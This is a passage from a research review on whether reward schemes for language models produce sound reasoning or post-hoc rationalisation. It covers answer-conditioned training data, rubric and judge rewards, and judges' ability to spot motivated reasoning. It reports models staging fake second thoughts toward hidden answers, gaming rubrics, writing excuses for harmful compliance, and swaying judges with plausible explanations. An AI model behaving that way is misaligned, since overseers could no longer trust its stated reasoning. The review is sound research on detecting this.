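Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to one of these controls in *Thinking Outside the Box*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a misleading plan with each training problem. They rewarded only correct final answers, not logic, so following the plan was a poor strategy. Before any training, a misleading plan lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2026 by 20 points. Fine-tuning on correct solutions that ignored the plan reduced this drop to 6.7 points, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 16.7.

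This is weak evidence that an outcome reward doesn't automatically teach a model to resist bad guidance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 10-point rise comes to three problems. On a shopping task with a larger model, the penalty rose only from 0.6 to 1.2 points. A misleading plan also differs from a false answer, since a model can't copy a plan as its final answer.

### What the 80% figure leaves open

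The test doesn't directly compare the "over 80%" result with the model's ordinary accuracy. The same model scored above 90% in the baseline experiment, where the prompt contained no answer, so it may still have some tendency to defer to the false answer.

The written results also don't include a number for the untrained model when it is given a false answer, so it's unclear whether training with the logic question reduced the model's tendency to justify false answers or merely didn't introduce it. The length of this training run is also missing. It matters because RLME's accuracy eventually collapsed in a longer run with the correctness question, and the logic question rewards correct answers even less directly.

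Random answers may also be too easy to dismiss. If a problem about downloads comes with the answer 7, the model can rule it out because the first month alone had 60. A harder test would supply the result of a likely mistake. For instance, forgetting the 30% reduction gives 420, and a model could defend that number without inventing anything as blatant as 300 downloads.

The test's most important limitation for the question of rationalisation is that it measures final answers, not whether the written reasoning produced them. A model could pass by doing easy arithmetic internally, ignoring the false answer, and writing out a derivation that played no part in its decision. Cutting the traces short, as Yu and colleagues did, would show whether the answers depended on them, but Rentschler and Roberts report no test of that kind. They do show that the choice of reward can change whether a small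 model accepts a false answer, which is useful but narrower than showing that a reward teaches it not to rationalise.

### When the answer comes from memory

Outside experiments, a model is more likely to have memorised an answer than to be given it in brackets. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) recreated this situation by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the answers to about 5,000 difficult mathematics problems, with worked solutions for only a fifth of the data. It did the same with medical questions. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems, so it could often earn an outcome reward by recalling the answer and making up the reasoning.

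Their method, HIPPO, compares the policy's reasoning with rationalisations. Whenever the policy answers correctly, the same model writes several more solutions with the answer in its prompt. A judge compares the original trace with each of these, and the trace earns a bonus if it wins more than half the comparisons. The table gives average accuracy on test questions.

| Reward | Mathematics and general reasoning | Medicine |
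|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Judge scores each trace on its own | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Judge compares each trace with rationalised ones (HIPPO) | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Scoring traces one at a time, as RLME does, gave worse results than using no judge. Lin and colleagues attribute this to weak judges. On single traces, two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters agreed with a stronger model's quality ratings only 53% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed 78% of the time, so accuracy doesn't depend on size alone, and RLME's judge may have been one of the better small ones.

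HIPPO beats the answer-only reward by only 1.5 points in one domain and 2.4 in the other. It also trains the policy to write traces that look better than rationalisations, but these could still be rationalisations. Still, the comparison includes the answer-only baseline that a claim about judges needs, and it suggests that simply asking a judge about the reasoning can backfire.

### Faithful to a passage

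Rentschler and Roberts also tried meta-questions on reading comprehension. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a passage, using 200 examples from each of eight public datasets. They rewarded one policy for matching the reference answer exactly. For another, they added RLME's reward to the exact-match reward. The judge assessed whether the passage supported the answer, whether the solution used only information from the passage, and whether the answer matched the correct one, which the prompt included.

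They then tested both policies on FaithEval-Counterfactual, a set of questions whose passages contradict common knowledge. A model succeeds by answering from the passage.

| Model | FaithEval-Counterfactual | Average on the eight training datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.2% | 32.8% |
| Exact-match reward | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Exact match plus meta-questions | 70.4% | 57.0% |

Neither policy had trained on FaithEval, so the extra 8.6 points suggest that sticking to the passage carried over to new material. However, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from exact matching alone. The meta-questions also used labels, since one of them showed the judge the correct answer.

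Nearly two-thirds of the accuracy loss on the training datasets came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the right answer may not appear in the passage. A judge that scores solutions on whether they use only supplied information might penalise such answers, although Rentschler and Roberts don't investigate the cause.

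"Faithful" has a different meaning here. An answer is faithful to a passage if the passage supports it. A reader can check this by comparing the two texts, but cannot check the faithfulness of a reasoning trace that way. Suppose a passage claims that water freezes at 50 °C, and a model answers "50 °C". The answer is faithful to the passage whether the model reasoned its way to it or picked out the only temperature in the passage and wrote an explanation afterwards.

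The two experiments reward opposite behaviour. A good model disregards a false statement in the prompt of the downloads problem but goes along with one on FaithEval, because the reading prompts instruct it to rely on the passage even if it seems wrong. A high FaithEval score is therefore no evidence that a model would resist a supplied answer.

### Training data written backwards

So far, justifying a known answer has been a side effect of the reward, but some developers have produced such justifications on purpose, as training data. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write reasoning for each training question, fine-tuned it on the traces that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. The model could learn nothing from questions it always got wrong, so they added a step they called "rationalization", in which they gave the model the correct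 answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt before training, as if the model had worked it out alone.

One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning given is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checking out, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense, which mostly restates the question. Even so, the rationalisation step raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.7% with the step and 10.1% without it, but the rationalised traces there covered only about 0.5% of the training problems. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote that the question implied the answer without explaining why, and they left the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem.

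*SkillFactory* (2025) continued the practice by giving a 7-billion-parameter model the answers to questions that were too hard for it and telling it never to mention the hint. The prompt suggested that the model write "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" and then reason towards the hinted answer. A filter removed any response containing the word "hint". These instructions are meant to prevent text like the downloads trace, which openly referred to the supplied answer. A model trained on the remaining responses learns from second thoughts that were staged to reach a known answer.

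Does hiding the answer at least make the reasoning less dependent on it? Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence, which they call anchoring, in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace. Trajectory anchoring is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token:

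(1/T) Σₜ [H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far)]

Here H is entropy and T is the length of the trace. If the model's uncertainty at some point is 2 bits without the answer and 1.2 bits with it, that point contributes 0.8. In practice, they sampled five points in each trace. Probabilistic anchoring instead measures how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the trace. It is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a sound derivation also makes its conclusion easier to predict.

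They compared a plain request for reasoning that leads to the answer, an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end, and their own method, in which the model first writes a skeleton of steps such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack". Each step is described without specific values ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full trace from the skeleton. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. Lower scores mean that a trace is closer to reasoning written without the answer. The last column gives the share of traces that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

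| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to conceal the answer made the answer's words appear slightly less often but increased the answer's influence on the next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of one, though I would not rely on the analogy.

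The increase was much smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 49.6 to 50.8, and a similar effect on an earlier measure largely disappeared after recalibration. The safer conclusion is that hiding the answer doesn't reduce its influence. Writing a skeleton first does seem to reduce that influence, although the model can still see the answer at both stages.

They then fine-tuned other models on such traces. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on traces from the plain request, and to 35.0% when the request included the instruction to conceal the answer. With the best version of the skeleton method, in which a specially trained teacher wrote the traces, the model scored 44.2%. The backwards reasoning may not account for all of these losses, because the training questions were mostly general requests with little competition mathematics.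 The AIME comparison also doesn't include a model trained on traces written without the answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write solutions to 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. They kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 71.7% on AIME. The copy trained on solutions written with the answer scored 78.9% and 44.4%. The difference in length between the two sets didn't explain the gap. The second copy did no worse on multiple-choice tests, where a model can choose an option without deriving it,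 which may be why STaR's extra step looked helpful on CommonsenseQA.

The habit also spread to new problems. When the prompt contained no answer, the copy trained on backwards reasoning stated its final answer within the first fifth of its trace 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other copy. Some newer methods train a model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see the answer. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these methods on models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the reported gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems.

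Lee and colleagues also kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. Asking the model to derive a solution first and then state the answer cut the loss on MATH-500 from 16.2 points to 4.3, and two more neutral wordings cut it to about 1 point. Most of the loss therefore came from asking the model to reach the answer rather than from showing it. If reinforcement learning works the same way, RLME may have succeeded with the logic question largely because it did not reward matching the supplied answer. However, fine-tuning on finished traces is a different process from reinforcement learning, so only the missing control could confirm this explanation or rule it out.

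## Do detailed rubrics produce sounder reasoning?

A judge given only a general question, such as whether the reasoning is logical, has to work out what a sound solution to the problem would contain. A rubric specifies this in advance. Mang and colleagues designed theirs to catch the errors they had found in false-positive solutions from their outcome-trained model.

### Six kinds of false positive

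In one study, researchers collected four solutions to each of 170 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four PhD students then classified the flawed solutions by hand.

| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions: using an operation without checking that it is allowed | Dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 |
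| Numerical coincidence: an invalid method happens to give the right number | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Miracle Steps: the right expression appears after invalid or unrelated steps | Writing *x* = 1003 after a confused passage that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Overgeneralisation: testing a few cases and declaring a rule | Checking *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that *n*² + *n* is always even | 21 |
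| Unverified assumption: assuming a special case that happens to be the right one | Treating a triangle as equilateral when looking for the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error: a mistake that never reaches the final answer | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults vary in seriousness. One extra line would repair a solution that divides by an expression without ruling out zero, but a Miracle Step contains no argument to repair.

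A single solution can contain several reasoning flaws. One problem asked for every pair of functions *f* and *g* that satisfies an equation for all positive integers *n*. The model tried two pairs that failed, then produced the correct one, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without explaining how it found it. Guessing a solution and testing it is a legitimate method, but the test has to cover every positive integer, and the model checked only *n* = 1 before accepting the pair. It then made a calculation error while trying to show that no other pair works, but the error didn't affect its answer.

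### Are Miracle Steps recalled answers?

When the model guessed without written steps, its guesses included the right answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of other false positives. Mang and colleagues considered several explanations for this. The problems were not easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems per attempt even with written reasoning. Blind guessing is also unlikely, because AIME answers range from 0 to 999 and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions. The model found the right answer about equally often on both test sets.

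They also doubt that the model was using rough shortcuts, because its candidate answers covered a wide range that varied from problem to problem. This is the weakest part of their case. One example is an AIME problem about a game played with a stack of up to 2024 tokens, which asks for how many stack sizes the second player can win. The correct answer is 809, almost exactly two-fifths of 2024. The model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three-quarters of 2024. A model that tried simple fractions of the largest number in the question would produce much the same list without having memorised anything.

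Mang and colleagues call memorisation a likely contributor and say the evidence for it is correlational. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the question of rationalisation. Whether the model remembered 809 or estimated it, it could reach the answer without a derivation, and an outcome reward would reinforce whatever text accompanied that answer.

### Building the rubric reward model

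The rubric reward model is a judge trained to mark solutions against a rubric written for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for every training problem. Its instructions banned vague criteria such as "rigor", asked for actions that a marker could observe, and required the criteria to be fair to any valid method. They included an example rubric for proving that four points form a square, with 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A student who proves only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape might be a rhombus that isn't a square. The researchers dropped problems that Gemini answered wrongly, which left about 9,000.

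Gemini then scored a range of good and bad solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. When people checked 1,320 of the scores, they disagreed with only 19.

Finally, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce Gemini's scores. It writes an analysis before scoring, unlike the judge in RLME, which has to respond at once. It learned first from examples and then from reinforcement learning, with the reward

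R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

so a prediction of 6 when Gemini gave 9 earns 0.7.

The finished judge detected false positives with an F1 of 0.693. Qwen3-4B reached 0.549 when given descriptions of the six kinds of error but no rubric. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores individual steps reached 0.381.

These figures don't show how much of the advantage comes from the rubrics, because the rubric judge had also trained on Gemini's scores and the generic check had not. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that comparing against Gemini as a direct scorer would be too expensive, at about 200 calls per problem. But that figure assumes Gemini scores every step of about ten solutions. Scoring each solution as a whole, without a rubric, would take about ten calls, and they had already paid for Gemini to score whole solutions with a rubric.

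The judge's scores tracked flaws closely, but some flawed solutions still received full marks. Among solutions that scored 0, 98.2% were false positives, compared with 17.6% of those that scored the maximum of 10.

### What changed in training

One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on an outcome reward and another on the rubric score alone, with the same problems and settings. The main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% for the outcome-trained policy and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one, or 8 and about 19 of the 30 problems.

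If only the answer counted, the scores would be 57.9% and 83.9%. So even after rubric training, the policy could find the right answer to about six of the 30 problems without ever giving reasoning that Gemini accepted. The measure is also very lenient, because one good attempt in a thousand is enough, so it describes what the policy can sometimes do. The advantage was smaller with fewer attempts.

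Three types of error also declined: Miracle Steps from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed traces that leave more room for mistakes.

One of their examples makes this plausible. Each round of a process reflects a point, moves it up by 2 and reflects it again, and the task is to find where the point started, given its position after six rounds. The outcome-trained policy undid the moves one at a time but counted each move as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Its answer was correct only because the point returns to its starting place every second round. The rubric-trained policy proved that the point does this, used it to get the answer, and then made an arithmetic slip in an unnecessary final check. Both solutions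 count as false positives, but the second contains a sound derivation.

However, these counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward couldn't have corrected them. A policy that had learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly would produce such solutions. Some of the missing Miracle Steps may therefore have become good enough to get full marks, which would have excluded them from the count.

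### Gemini as author and examiner

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the judge's training examples and verified the final results, so it might favour solutions that match its own preferences. To check this, Mang and colleagues had people label 859 solutions with correct answers from the two policies. Gemini agreed with them 88% of the time. It accepted only 1 of the 153 flawed solutions from the rubric-trained policy, compared with 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained one, so it doesn't seem to have favoured the rubric-trained policy. Most of its errors came from being too strict. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound, at nearly the same rate for both policies.

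The same labels suggest a smaller improvement than the headline figures do. People found flaws in 38% of the outcome-trained policy's correct answers and 33% of the rubric-trained policy's, a difference that could be due to chance. Mang and colleagues collected these labels to test Gemini, not to compare the policies, and they count a slip in a final check the same as a Miracle Step. Even so, there is better evidence that rubric training made errors less serious than that it made them much rarer.

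The judge also stayed fixed while the policy changed. The researchers worry that it may undervalue valid methods it has never seen, and they propose updating it alongside the policy. The policy could also learn to exploit a fixed judge's weaknesses, though 200 training steps may be too few for that to show. As evidence against padding, they note that longer traces were slightly less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). This is weak evidence, because hard problems tend to produce traces that are both long and wrong.

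### Checkpoints from the model's own solutions

In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model's own successful attempts at problems with images, rather than from a stronger model's idea of a good solution. The model attempted each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reached the right answer, a larger language model compared those attempts and listed the steps they shared as checkpoints, about 3.5 per problem. During training, a judge assessed what fraction of the checkpoints each new trace met, and the reward combined this fraction with a score for the answer.

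The rationale is that a step found in most successful solutions is probably necessary, while a blunder is more likely to appear in only one. In one example, a folding door is 8 units wide and made of rhombuses 0.4 units across, so it contains 20 of them. In one trace, the model calculated 20, halved it without justification, added 1 to get 11, and then wrote that "the correct number of rhombuses should be 20". Few other traces would include the halving and adding, so those steps wouldn't become a checkpoint.

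If most of the successful traces share a mistake, though, the mistake can become a checkpoint. The larger model had instructions to verify the calculations, which should catch some of these mistakes. The method also skips the hardest problems, which the model rarely solves, so only 67% of the training problems got a rubric.

Jia and colleagues report more "faithful" reasoning, but their main measure checks only whether the conclusion of the trace matches the final answer. It catches a trace whose reasoning leads to 11 when the final answer is 20, but a well-written rationalisation passes because it is written to reach the chosen answer. A separate check, more relevant to soundness, used GPT-4o to assess 100 solutions at a time and found better reasoning than after outcome-reward training.

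### Scoring one step at a time

Most rubrics still give the whole trace a single score, so good and bad steps get the same reward. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. They estimated that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right.

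Their rubrics come from GPT-5, which compared its own correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. One problem gives *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4, and asks for *xy* + 1/(*xy*). The rubric has three recommended steps:

- Multiply the two equations to get 12.
- Expand the product to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*).
- Subtract 2 to get 10.

It also lists forgetting the 2 as a pitfall and gives a bonus for not solving for *x* and *y* separately. A judge decides which items apply and which numbered step each belongs to. The algorithm then compares that step's score with the scores for the same-numbered step in other attempts, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the answer. Only the tokens in that step receive the adjustment. The comparison is rough, because step 3 of one solution may serve a different purpose from step 3 of another.

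The 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 67.3% across six mathematics tests after training on answers alone, 69.0% with one rubric score per response and 72.5% with step-level scores. The corresponding averages for a 32-billion-parameter policy were 72.3%, 73.1% and 75.8%. Most of the improvement over answer-only training therefore came from assigning rubric scores to individual steps rather than from using a rubric at all.

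There is much less evidence about soundness. Xie and colleagues measure it with a "Faithful Reasoning Rate", the share of problems a model answers correctly with no wrong steps. They report a rate of 34.5% after training with whole-response scores and 46.7% after training with step-level scores, based on one attempt at each of about 30 AIME problems. With step-level scores, all 14 right answers had no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 12 with whole-response scores and all four from the untrained model. The model trained with step-level scores therefore solved two more problems than the one trained with whole-response scores and had two fewer right answers with flawed reasoning. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

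The policy trained on whole-response scores also learned to produce responses that look careful, averaging 25.4 phrases of self-correction per response on AIME, compared with 0.9 for the untrained model and 14.8 with step-level scores. In one attempt it used 63 and ran out of space before giving an answer. Xie and colleagues blame the rubric score for rewarding visible effort. They may be right, but they give no count for a policy trained only on answers, which might also have learned to use more of these phrases. They also argue that separating the two rewards removes the incentive to game the rubric. I don't think it does, because the rubric score still adds to the total reward, so a step that the judge wrongly scores highly still raises it.

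### Criteria that the policy writes

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes both the solutions and the criteria for judging them. For each problem, it makes eight attempts and proposes criteria. The algorithm keeps a criterion if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with answering correctly across those attempts. The policy is also rewarded for the share of its criteria that are kept, which favours more informative criteria as training goes on.

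With so few attempts, many criteria can pass this filter by chance. Suppose four of the eight attempts are right, and five meet a criterion that has nothing to do with correctness. If three of those five are right, the correlation is 0.26 and the criterion passes. At least three of the five will be right by chance half the time.

This also affects how to read their most striking result. Accuracy improved even when the policy received only the rubric reward, with none for right answers, whereas random rewards brought no improvement. But the criteria had been selected using the answer key, which kept those that right attempts met more often. Even a meaningless criterion that passed this filter would give right attempts a higher reward on average. A better control would assign random verdicts and then apply the same filter.

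Combined with the outcome reward, the rubrics raised average accuracy across seven tests by about 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 0.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. Sheng and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning became sounder. One of their sample criteria awards 3 points for a clear hierarchical layout, "e.g., bullet points". A policy can learn to use bullet points without learning to reason, though orderly solutions may well be right more often.

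### Compared with a general question

To see what a rubric adds, a study must also train policies with a general judge for comparison. Two studies did this: one by Jia and colleagues, and *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026). The second study built a checklist of errors from 200 wrong solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model. The checklist covers a whole field, such as competition mathematics, instead of a single problem. A solution earns a reward only if the judge finds none of the listed errors.

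| Study and measure | Answer key only | General judge | Rubric or checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: correct answers | 53.8% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| Jia and colleagues: correct answers that match the trace | 47.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Weir and colleagues: correct answers | 16.1% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

In both studies, specific criteria worked better than a general question. Jia and colleagues added the judges' scores to the answer key, while Weir and colleagues replaced it with them, which is why their general judge fell so far behind. Weir and colleagues' checklist made up most of the difference without needing an answer for every training problem, although it worked best with an added penalty for very short traces. Part of the rubric's advantage in Jia and colleagues' study may be specific to images, because their judge received only text and, without a rubric, had little information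 about what the picture showed.

A rubric helps a judge most when it supplies facts that the judge would otherwise have to work out. In the problem about *x* and *y*, the judge only has to look for the 12 and the missing 2. But rewarding a policy for meeting listed criteria can also teach it to neglect whatever the list omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies could do better on the listed criteria while factual precision, relevance and conciseness got worse, even when a strong judge applied the rubric correctly. The rubric can also be wrong. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence could not settle the question, yet a model-written rubric gave an unsupported definite answer 64 more points than an honest one.

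### Expected steps around a recalled answer

Suppose a policy has memorised that the answer to the problem about *x* and *y* is 10. It could write out the three recommended steps and earn every point, including the bonus. The trace would be both a rationalisation and a complete proof, since for a problem this short, knowing which steps to write is the same as knowing how to solve it.

The risk is greater when a policy can meet a criterion merely by claiming to have met it. "Shows that no other solutions exist" requires an argument, but a careless judge may accept a confident statement that there are none. The judge's instructions in *OPD Before RL* (2026) list similar shortcuts, such as repeating a criterion's wording without doing the calculation it calls for, or declaring a response complete and correct. A policy that already has the answer can also make its claims agree with that answer,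 which makes unsupported claims harder to catch.

One result suggests that rubric training did more than teach Mang and colleagues' policy to present recalled answers more convincingly. The rubric-trained policy found the right answer to about eight more AIME 2024 problems than the comparison policy, though both started from the same model and so could recall the same answers. Better presentation alone wouldn't produce that gain. But more varied guesses might, given 1,024 attempts, and AIME 2024 is older than the model, so its answers could have been in the training data.

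Cutting the reasoning traces short would help to settle whether the policy now derives its answers or has learned to fill in steps between the question and an answer it remembers, but none of these rubric studies reports doing this. The model that Lin and colleagues trained to memorise answers would be a good subject, because the experimenters know which answers it memorised.

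## How well do judges recognise rationalised reasoning?

A reward for good reasoning can discourage rationalisation only if the judge notices it. Howe and Carroll, whose model defended writing a racist essay as a way to combat racism, also measured how well other models could spot such reasoning.

### Reasoning that bends the rules

They trained the model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings, each with its own rewarded behaviour and opposing principles.

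| Setting | Behaviour rewarded in training | What the principles called for |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Weighing the risks and avoiding harm |
| Risky | Recommending the safe option | Recommending the gamble |
| Safe | Recommending the gamble | Recommending the safe option |
| Now | Recommending a larger reward later | Recommending a smaller reward at once |
| Later | Recommending a smaller reward at once | Recommending a larger reward later |

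In all five settings, the model followed the principles less often as training went on. Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge the model's reasoning. Given the principles, the request and the trace, the judge gave a score from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). Its instructions listed warning signs, such as logical jumps and vague statements. The average score rose steadily during training in every setting.

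One of the authors then rated 50 traces on the same scale. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case, they were at opposite ends of the scale. When Howe and Carroll grouped scores of 1 and 2 as genuine and 3 to 5 as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

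If two raters agree on 90% of traces and would agree on 50% by chance, for example, kappa is 0.8.

That is good agreement, but all 50 traces came from one training round in the Later setting, and the human rater was an author who presumably expected to find motivated reasoning. Each experiment ran only once. The curve would also rise if the judge gave a high score to any trace that ended by breaking the principles. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test the judge on traces that break the principles openly, without excuses.

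The prompts may also have encouraged excuses. Outside HarmBench, Howe and Carroll asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

In a separate test of whether answers complied with the principles, a small judge sometimes did worse when it could also see the reasoning, while the reasoning misled the stronger Gemini judge in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases. The small judge's result is a concern for RLME, whose baseline policy and judge were the same 4-billion-parameter model. It is also unclear how much of its advantage a stronger judge would keep when judging larger trained models, since nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on them. Stronger judges may also refuse to score some responses. Howe and Carroll first tried Gemini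 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both refused to score most of the HarmBench responses because of their content.

### The right verdict for different reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdict without noticing what is wrong with a response. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this with a score they call rationale consistency. They used a dataset in which experts had compared two responses to the same request and explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into specific reasons, and the researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven reasons. The judge being tested had to list five reasons before giving its verdict. Another model then paired each of the judge's reasons with at most one of the expert's, so that a single broad remark could not count several times.

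Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' reasons that the judge also found:

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / |Hₖ|

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, |Hₖ| is the number of expert reasons in comparison *k*, and Sₖ is the total score of the best matching, in which a full match counts as 1.

One request asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred response B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

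| Expert's reason | Found by o3 | Found by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **75%** | **0%** |

o3-mini gave response B credit for its emoji and for a heading that described its advertisements as under 100 characters, without counting the characters. Across the whole test, o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

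A low rationale consistency score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad. Two competent people can find different faults in the same response, and a judge that gave five valid reasons would still score zero if the expert had listed different ones. The metric also covers only the reasons a judge writes down, which may not be the ones that determined its verdict. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch between the judge's reasons and the expert's "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and their results don't show pretence.

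Their training experiment gives stronger evidence of a problem. They trained judges with two rewards. One depended only on whether the verdict matched the expert's, while the other multiplied that score by a score for the judge's reasons, much as DeepSeek did for its proof judge. The score for reasons was higher when those matching the expert's came earlier in the judge's list. Suppose the expert gives four reasons and the judge lists three, two of which match. The score is (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.5 if the matches are first and second, and (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29 if they are second and third.

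| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, same kind of data | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Both judges learned to give the right verdict about equally often on the training data. But one was rewarded only for its verdicts, and it cited less evidence and relied more on general praise, as if it had picked a winner first. Similarly, the traces of many of Yu and colleagues' puzzle-solving policies became vaguer as their answers improved.

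Rewarding the reasons also improved verdicts on new tests. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. However, rationale consistency on creative writing rose by only 1.4 points, so the judge may have learned mostly what this group of experts tends to mention. The method also needs experts' written reasons, which are expensive. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

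### Does a good explanation sway the verdict?

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested judges on rationalisations directly. They showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, which was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. In one condition, the answer came with an ordinary justification that GPT-5.4 mini had written after the answer was fixed. Adding these justifications lowered the judges' average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers.

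Judges could have become worse at telling right from wrong, or they could simply have become more lenient. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two quantities:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, *d′* goes from 0.54 to 0.61 and *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge and found the same pattern, with a clear shift towards accepting answers and no clear change in how well the judges separated right answers from wrong ones.

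Like strictness, leniency does little harm in training if it applies equally to every solution. But explanations vary in how convincing they are, and a policy can learn to write more convincing ones.

Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, so they weren't just responding to extra text. Their verdicts evidently depended on whether an explanation supported the answer, but the judges often failed to check whether it matched the image.

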